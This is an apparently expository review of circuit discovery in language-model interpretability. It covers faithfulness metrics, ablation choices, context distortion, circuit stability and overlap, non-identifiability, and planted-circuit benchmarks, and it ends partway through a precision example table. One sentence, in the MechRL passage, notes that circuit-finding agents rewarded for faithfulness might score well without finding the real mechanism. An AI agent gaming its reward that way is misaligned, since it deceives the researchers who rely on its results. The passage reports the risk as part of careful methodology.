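- Computing the averages from more prompts raised the score. An average over about four prompts was enough to reproduce the 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that averages over so few prompts push the model towards particular wrong names.
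- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores than dividing one average by the other, as Wang and colleagues had done.

A faithfulness score can depend on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 7 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 5. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so the circuit recovers 87.5% of the full model's average. If we divide first, the circuit recovers 200% on the first prompt and 71% on the second, which average 136%.

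Neither result describes how well the circuit matches the model on a typical prompt. On IOI, the percentages for single prompts varied widely, and a few exceeded 10,000%. These probably come from prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name, so the calculation divides by a number close to 0. Averaging before dividing avoids this problem but hides the variation. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the worst cases and found ordinary prompts on which the IOI and docstring circuits behave very differently from the full model.

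An average faithfulness far above 100% is a warning sign. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes a feature circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, on one kind of sentence that readers tend to misread at first. The score is probably this high because the circuit lacks many of the features that favour the misreading.

The choice of ablation can decide whether a circuit seems to work at all. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When its discoverers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, it could still pick the right sport. When Miller and colleagues used resampling instead, its accuracy fell to 0%. Resampling inserts signals from an athlete who plays a different sport, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer,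 whereas averages leave it to choose among the three sports without that push. The original study was only meant to find where the model recalls the fact, and its conclusion still holds, because ablating the circuit itself destroyed the model's performance with either kind of replacement.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a toy transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces that information with an identical copy.

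This explains why ACDC did not perfectly recover the planted circuits when Conmy and colleagues tested it with counterfactual values. They had compared its output with the circuits needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared it with the circuits needed under resampling, ACDC got a perfect score, as did two other methods adapted to work on edges.

For IOI, zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name, while replacing activations with their averages over IOI prompts suits one that only has to choose between names. The text used to compute the averages also matters. A reader of the blog post pointed out that averages over ordinary web text should work about as well as zeros for the first kind of circuit, and whoever replied agreed.

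*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. A circuit must stay faithful, within a set tolerance, for every replacement value in a continuous range, and a verification program must prove this. This avoids relying on one arbitrary value, but researchers still have to choose the range.

### Comparing circuits with chance

A faithfulness score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict statistical tests of whether a circuit has the properties that an ideal one would have:

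- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything from 40 to 60%.
- **Independence:** with the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that doesn't belong there. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed single edges from those. An edge passes if it matters more than 90% of the random ones.

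They tested two circuits planted in toy transformers, which passed all three tests, and four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

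The docstring result is unclear. The paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but according to its appendix, fewer than half of the edges matter significantly more than random ones. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this means only that the test found no relationship. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test misses a real one.

The failures on minimality were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. When studies use these circuits as references, an automatic method scores lower for leaving out an unnecessary edge.

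The circuits did better against random ones. Those for IOI and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, but this is a weak test because a random circuit of that size will almost always lack some edge that the task needs. Random circuits of the same size as the one under test are even easier to beat. In a more recent study, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100.

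*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests a different comparison, which is to apply the same discovery method to networks with no learned mechanism, such as copies with randomised weights. If *n* of *B* random networks yield explanations that fit at least as well as the original, the p-value is

p = (n + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 99 random networks does as well, p is 0.01. Unlike a comparison with random circuits in the original model, this test can expose a method that finds convincing circuits even in random networks.

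Some researchers add checks that don't rely on faithfulness. *MechRL* (2026) trains AI agents to find circuits and rewards them for faithfulness, so an agent might score well without finding the mechanism. The paper therefore also checks whether the circuit contains the components that people had already identified, and whether the model fails without the circuit.

Knocking out a circuit to test it can also mislead. Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit with counterfactual values changed the model's behaviour more than knocking out the whole model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern for the attention heads in the IOI circuit. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation, so they warn against judging a circuit by knockout alone.

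### Context distortion

In October 2026 Geng and colleagues proposed a reason why scores depend so much on the ablation. The components in a circuit normally also receive signals from the rest of the model. When researchers replace those signals, the components receive different inputs and can give different outputs, even though the circuit itself hasn't changed. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

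Suppose a component in the circuit outputs max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), where *a* comes from inside the circuit and *b* from outside. On the current prompt, *a* is 2.

| Source of *b* | Value of *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Another prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

If this output were the whole logit difference, the same circuit would recover 150%, 50% or 0% of it in the three tests. A different component that gave 0.7 whatever happened outside the circuit would come closer to the intact output in all three. A circuit can therefore score well because its components' output stays close to its intact value when outside signals are replaced, even if the model doesn't rely on those components.

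Grant and colleagues had already found that many kinds of intervention often produce unnatural activations. Geng and colleagues wanted to know whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit.

To separate problems with the score from problems with the search, they made pairs of circuits without using a discovery method. They started with published circuits for IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and predicting the letters of an acronym, and with ten planted circuits from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known mechanisms. They removed some components from each circuit and added the same number from outside it. The edits ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions of each. For IOI, this gave 180 edited circuits of 963 edges each, or 16,110 pairs. All circuits for a task were the same size, so neither circuit in a pair had an advantage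 from keeping more of the model.

They scored each circuit *S* in two ways:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit)

Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model

The two scores use separate sets of 100 prompts. For greater-than, Q counts any later year as correct. Geng and colleagues calculated F with resampling, averages and zeros but always used resampling for Q. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower, faithfulness misranks the pair when

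Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

### How often faithfulness picks the worse circuit

The table shows how often faithfulness misranked pairs of edited circuits. The numbers in brackets are the average difference in Q, in percentage points, between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
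| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs. Zero ablation did much worse, and on greater-than it misranked more than half of them. On the ten planted tasks, resampling misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs.

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from four discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. They ran each method up to 30 times per task and compared its circuits with one another. These are the misranking rates on the four tasks with published circuits:

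| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Under resampling, the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are well above those for edited circuits, but many of the edited pairs were easy to rank. On average, IOI circuits with one edge swapped agreed with the full model on 99% of answers, while those with 75% of their edges swapped agreed on 48%. Circuits from repeated runs of one method are usually much closer in quality, so they are easier to misrank. The higher rates therefore don't show that discovery methods make the score less reliable.

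Using a different output measure didn't prevent misranking. Across all four methods under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probabilities 17.6%.

To test whether context distortion was the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits found by the discovery methods. The circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least 0.5 points, and the worse one had the higher faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model, without changing either circuit, and recalculated F. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, restoring signals into 80% of the eligible components at first and 5% by the end.

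In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring the signals into 5% of the components was enough. In the typical case, this meant restoring 17 connections into a single component.

### Better answers or better mechanisms?

The weak point in the argument is its use of Q to determine which circuit is better. Q is itself a kind of faithfulness score, because calculating it also involves replacing everything outside the circuit.

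When F is computed with zero ablation, a misranking means that it disagrees with resampling, and the comparison doesn't show which is right. Miller and colleagues' toy transformer illustrates that a circuit can do well in one test and badly in the other because it has to perform a different task in each. The 53.4% for greater-than therefore shows that zero-ablation scores predict performance under resampling poorly, but not that they favour the wrong mechanism.

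The planted circuits give better evidence against zero ablation, because the original circuit contains the known mechanism and the edits remove parts of it. On one InterpBench task, zero ablation wrongly gave the edited circuit a higher score than the original in 71.7% of comparisons. On average, those edited circuits matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the originals did.

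When F uses resampling, both scores involve the same kind of ablation, so context distortion affects both. But they use different prompts and measure different things. KL divergence compares whole distributions, while Q compares only the answers. Suppose the full model gives two names probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit changes the answer with a KL divergence of only 0.007, while the second keeps the answer with a KL divergence of 0.69. The second circuit scores better on Q, even though the first is much closer to the full model's probabilities. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can disagree in this way.

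Many of the misrankings under resampling are also close to ties. Among circuits from discovery methods on the four tasks with published circuits, the median difference in Q between misranked circuits was 0.67 points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on most of these tasks 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Differences that large were more common among edited circuits, where they occurred in 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs.

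The restoration experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but it is weaker evidence that they had hidden the better mechanism. Restored signals may carry information that the circuit can't compute for itself, and restoring most of them brings both circuits closer to the full model. Geng and colleagues also ran no matched random controls, so we don't know how often the same search, with up to 50 attempts, could reverse a ranking that was already correct. Chance differences between prompts probably don't explain the reversals, though, because most of the restorations that worked on the first set of prompts also worked on the second.

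Q also fails to single out the true mechanism when researchers know it. On nine of the ten planted tasks, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the planted circuit, and on the tenth they tied at 100%. Q can't distinguish circuits that contain the planted mechanism from circuits that produce the same answers in another way. EAP-IG's circuits may contain the planted mechanism, because Geng and colleagues had to expand the planted circuits from 9–30 edges to 72–587 to run them in their tests, and gave the discovery methods the same number of edges. Or they may work in another way, since two different circuits can both be faithful, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* calls circuit non-uniqueness.

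On docstring completion, the published circuit agreed with the full model on only 34% of answers, and the best method's circuits averaged 37%, so even the better circuit in a pair may explain little. Geng and colleagues accept that they have shown that faithfulness scores can misrank circuits by behaviour, but not by mechanism. Their results are a good reason not to choose between circuits based on a small difference in faithfulness or on zero ablation alone, but they don't show how often doing so leads to the wrong mechanism.

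## Whether the same task yields the same circuit

If a new sample of prompts or another run of the same method gives a different circuit, it is hard to defend the common claim that a faithful circuit is the way the model does the task. Edge pruning gave Bhaskar and colleagues different circuits when they changed only the random start. The method may be noisy, the model may do the task in several ways, or many sets of edges may describe one mechanism equally well.

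### What overlap can and cannot show

Most studies compare two circuits by intersection over union (the Jaccard index), which is the number of edges or nodes in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common score 50 / 150 = 0.33, so a score can look low even when the circuits share half their edges.

A difference in size between two circuits also lowers their overlap score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports a score of 0.086 for two greater-than circuits with 28 and 10 edges, so they share three edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one, the score would have been only 0.36.

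A score also needs a comparison with chance. If two random circuits each contain a share *p* of the model's edges, their expected overlap is about

p / (2 − p)

If two circuits of the same size are chosen at random, their expected overlap, measured as intersection over union, is about 0.005 when each has 1% of the edges and 0.33 when each has half of them. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore strong evidence that two very small circuits share structure, but it is no evidence of shared structure between circuits that each contain half the edges.

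Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the rule for breaking ties can greatly change how similar circuits appear. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, and compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The lists had an average overlap of 0.666, but many heads had the same number of connections, and the software had kept whichever of these came first in its numbering. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the average overlap for the same circuits fell to 0.028.

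Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random choices weighted by score. Even a high overlap can be close to chance. Two extractions from the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80 on this measure, but in the sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report their rule for ties and a random baseline with any overlap.

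Overlap also counts every edge equally, so losing an essential edge lowers the score no more than losing a useless one. Researchers have to run two circuits to find out whether they do the same thing.

### Resampling prompts and changing settings

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a statistical problem. An edge gets a different score on each pair of prompts, and researchers average the scores in a sample to estimate the average over all prompts of that kind. Méloux's team measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small on individual pairs of prompts, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the gradient estimate adds noise to the existing variation.

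Averaging over prompts should remove much of this variation. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But a circuit needs a cut-off, and edges with scores close to it can move in or out of the circuit when the sample of prompts changes.

To measure the effect on circuits, they bootstrapped 100 new datasets, drawing prompts from the original with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They did this for IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, redrawing old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones. The paraphrase figure excludes subject-verb agreement, but that can't explain the result for newly generated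 prompts.

Many of these circuits also matched the full model poorly. The bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts on average. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, seven combinations of settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The study may therefore overstate the instability of circuits good enough to publish. The two greater-than circuits with only three edges in common are more worrying, because they matched the model about equally well, each disagreeing with it on about 20% of prompts. Both came from the same scoring method, but they used different ways of combining scores across prompts and different kinds of replacement value.

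Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They distinguish instability from non-identifiability, a deeper problem in which several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. More prompts or better estimates could reduce instability but would not help with non-identifiability.

ACDC gives different circuits even on the same prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shuffled the arbitrary order in which ACDC tests the heads within each layer. On IOI, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which only 174 appeared in every run. Many OR gates in the model would explain this, since ACDC deletes whichever of a gate's inputs it tests first.

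The researchers also changed what edge pruning had to preserve. IOI circuits trained to match the model's whole output distribution overlapped by at least 0.34. When training rewarded only the right name, a looser target that more circuits can meet, the lowest overlap was 0.06.

### Several mechanisms in one dataset

Averaging scores over a dataset assumes that the model handles all prompts the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't by mixing addition problems with an object-tracking task. In the object-tracking task, the prompt lists each box's contents and the model has to name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. Each circuit had 5% of the model's edges.

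| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on object tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Object tracking | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the object-tracking circuit and 2% in neither. A faithful circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms without its score showing this.

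The same could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. For example, they used three people instead of two in IOI. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, in up to three models. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

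| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Object tracking | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Faithfulness could drop sharply when a circuit was tested on different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all.

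To find such differences without knowing the variants, Rai and colleagues add a step before discovery:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt, and group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Run the usual discovery method on each group.

This separated different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, the groups mostly matched the variants. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random groups showed a division in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers also gave the method the number of variants, which someone studying a new task wouldn't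 know. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each IOI prompt that the model gets right, and finds that the circuits cluster by prompt format. The clusters depend most on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on the wording in Pythia.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the target next. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture, which makes five conditions. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

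The circuits looked specialised. In every model, they overlapped slightly more within a band than between bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, only about a quarter of a circuit's edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions.

The apparent specialisation mostly disappeared when the circuits were run. When edges that ACDC had found for only one condition were added to the edges common to all conditions, they improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as in their own. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered essentially all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model. Repeated runs on the same band showed a similar pattern. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet circuits did as well on the other runs' test prompts as on their own. None of the five models reaches the proposed stability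 threshold of 0.8, even within a band, although the circuits work equally well.

To show that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to answer by two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the text or recall an answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

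They also transplanted the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. This evidence is limited because the swaps that worked best were in late layers, where the residual stream may already encode the answer, so they reveal little about how the model computed it.

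### Where the two accounts conflict

Both studies reject low overlap between circuits as proof of different mechanisms and test circuits on each other's prompts, but they interpret one-way transfer differently. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on prompts with common words, while circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges. Rai and colleagues, who found one-way transfer in 86 of 136 pairs, think it suggests that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap.

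Circuit size can't explain those 86 pairs, because all of the circuits kept the same share of edges, but a single mechanism could. Easy prompts may need only part of that mechanism, so a method that scores edges on easy prompts will rank the mechanism's other edges too low to keep. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are harder to explain this way, which makes them the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

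Much of the remaining conflict comes from what the studies varied. Changing word frequency keeps the prompt's structure the same, but adding a person or asking about a different position may require different processing. The two studies agree on repeated sequences, which are close to the copying task in Pythia. There, all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions.

Transfer tests can also suggest a shared mechanism where there is none, or miss one that exists. A circuit that works on two kinds of prompt may contain two mechanisms, as the addition and object-tracking mixture did. A circuit that fails on new prompts may contain only one of two routes that the full model always uses together, if that route is weaker on those prompts. The circuits in Pythia don't distinguish token positions, so two mechanisms that used the same edges at different positions would look identical.

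### Circuits that every task shares

A circuit could be stable across prompts simply because the model needs those components for every task. Li and Subramani therefore measured consistency across prompts separately from specificity to a task. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of nodes. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that made this top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

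| Measure | Heads and whole MLPs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (EAP-IG / RelP) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's (EAP-IG / RelP) | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. The neuron circuit for IOI was an exception, since ablating it didn't affect accuracy on IOI at all. SAE features, tested only in Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons.

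Whole MLPs account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the other three, all attention heads, attended mostly to the start of the text, as heads often do when there is no useful information to move. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Switching off an entire MLP is likely to hurt performance on almost any task, and it did so whether Li and Subramani replaced its outputs with zeros or with averages.

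Circuits made only of heads can be more specific. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests with counterfactual values, removing the heads that exact noising ranked highest hurt performance on their own task much more than on the others. Li and Subramani's result is therefore a warning about circuits that include whole MLPs, not proof that specific circuits are impossible at this level. Even in their study, the components found only in the addition circuit were fairly specific, since ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

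The scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Someone comparing an EAP-IG circuit from one study with a RelP circuit from another could easily mistake the effect of the scoring method for a difference between tasks.

### Whether the evidence can single out one circuit

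In a small enough network, researchers can test every circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

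Starting from the algorithm didn't yield a single explanation either. The researchers wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, then searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the gates should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger but also has to perform far more tasks, so these trends don't show how many explanations to expect for one.

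*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for alternative circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. It learns one mask over the edges, then another with a penalty for every edge it reuses. On IOI this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit always ranked the right name above the wrong one. The two circuits were mostly different, with only 96 edges in common, an overlap of 4.1%. The paper describes this as close to chance, though random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

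The paper's claim that the circuits have no common core is less convincing. Over 20 runs with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them, but 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Those 11 edges alone were enough to select the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them were enough to do so 86.7% of the time.

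The three edges run from the input to the first MLP, to the value of head 10.7, and to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which in the intact model attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's query or key, so it probably attends about equally to every position. Because "John" appears twice, the head would lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", which is enough to get the answer right. If so, the circuit solves the task differently from the intact model and should not count as a rival account of how the model works.

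The researchers also argue that no edge in the core is essential. When they banned all three edges, they couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole, but they could once they separated the prompts by the order of the names. Separating the prompts makes the task easier, however. If every prompt has the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the answer is always the first name, and a circuit can find it without detecting that "John" is repeated.

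The paper's theoretical argument is that there are too many possible circuits for only one to fit. Suppose that 20 edges each add a fixed, positive amount to the logit difference, for a total of 4. These edges have over a million subsets, whose sums all lie between 0 and 4, so at least two sums must be within 0.000004 of each other. The proof extends this idea to circuits with little overlap, assuming effects add up approximately and the model prefers the right answer by a clear margin. It shows that different circuits can give the same answers, but not that the model uses each of them.

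Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Someone who wants to stop a behaviour can disable a circuit and see whether the behaviour stops. But to show that the model uses one algorithm and not another, a researcher needs a test on which the two would give different results. Choosing the smallest circuit can't replace that test, because Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation either.

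## Testing methods on planted circuits

Researchers can test a discovery method by building a model with a circuit they chose and checking whether the method finds that circuit. Tests on an ordinary trained model can't show which of several faithful circuits is the right one, because nobody knows the answer.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately corresponds to an MLP, and one that selects some positions and averages their values corresponds to an attention head.

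For example, this program calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x":

1. Mark each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 if not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Miller and colleagues' toy transformer does the same calculation.

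Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each node could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and input length are limited.
3. Translate each node separately into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
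6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled "x" program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. One MLP computes the marks and one attention head averages them, so the circuit is known exactly.

Compiled models are tidier than trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting program was still almost perfectly accurate, but it now stored each number's target position as a single value instead of using a separate dimension for each position, so its original labels no longer described it correctly.

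Writing RASP programs is also slow. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 of them, with their compiled models. Thurnherr and Scheurer tried generating the programs with language models, but GPT-4 Turbo got only 57 of 101 (56%) right with five attempts at each, compared with 96% when it wrote the same algorithms in Python. The two researchers wrote the missing programs by hand. To count as correct, a program and its compiled transformer both had to give the right output on 1,000 test inputs. Most of the programs are simple, with three to ten RASP operations, but the longest has 43.

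### Training a model around a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to train models that contain a chosen circuit. It builds on interchange intervention training, which matches each variable in a program to a component of the model. This method patches a variable and its matching component with their values from another input, and trains the model to give the same output as the program.

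This allows the other components to interfere. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the model adds the outputs of three components. Component A outputs 3x + 2, B outputs x and C outputs −x. For x = 1, the model correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Patching A with its value for x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, the correct output for x = 4. But patching B in the same way gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B affects the output even though it has no role in the program.

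Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for this. Let *b* and *s* be two random inputs, *V* a variable in the program and *U* a component with no role. Training minimises three losses:

- **Matching:** the difference between the program's output on *b*, with *V* set to its value on *s*, and the model's output on *b* after the same patch to the component matched with *V*.
- **Strictness:** the difference between the correct answer for *b* and the model's output on *b* when *U* has its value from *s*.
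- **Behaviour:** the difference between the correct answer for *b* and the model's unpatched output.

In the example, the strictness loss compares 8 with the correct answer, 5, and pushes B to stop varying with the input. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant.

In the first 16 models, Gupta and colleagues patched one spare component at a time, so spare components could still act as backups for one another. For 69 later models, they patched each spare component with a probability of 50%, so that several changed together. The full collection has 86 models. Of these, 85 are based on RASP programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one does a simplified version of IOI.

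The training worked when they tested components one at a time. Patching a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs in any of the 16 main models, and usually none. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages lowered performance more. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%, and on the "x" program no output was within 0.05 of the correct value. Even the planted circuit can therefore fail a faithfulness test that uses averages. It does much better when the patches use values from other inputs, as they did in training. With patches of this kind, Geng and colleagues found that the planted circuits in ten of the later models, which they used to study misranking, reproduced at least 97% of the models' answers.

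Models trained around a planted circuit look more like ordinary models than compiled models do. On one task, the KL divergence between a model's weight distribution and that of an ordinary trained model was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the one trained around the circuit.

### Scoring a method against the known circuit

With a known circuit, researchers can count a method's mistakes. Precision is the share of the edges it kept that belong to the circuit. Recall is the share of the circuit's edges that it kept. Suppose a model has seven edges, three of them in the circuit, and a method gives them these scores:

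| Edge | Score | In the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 | No |
| C | 0.60 | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | No |
| E | 0.20 | Yes |
| F | 0.10 | No |
| G | 0.05 | No |

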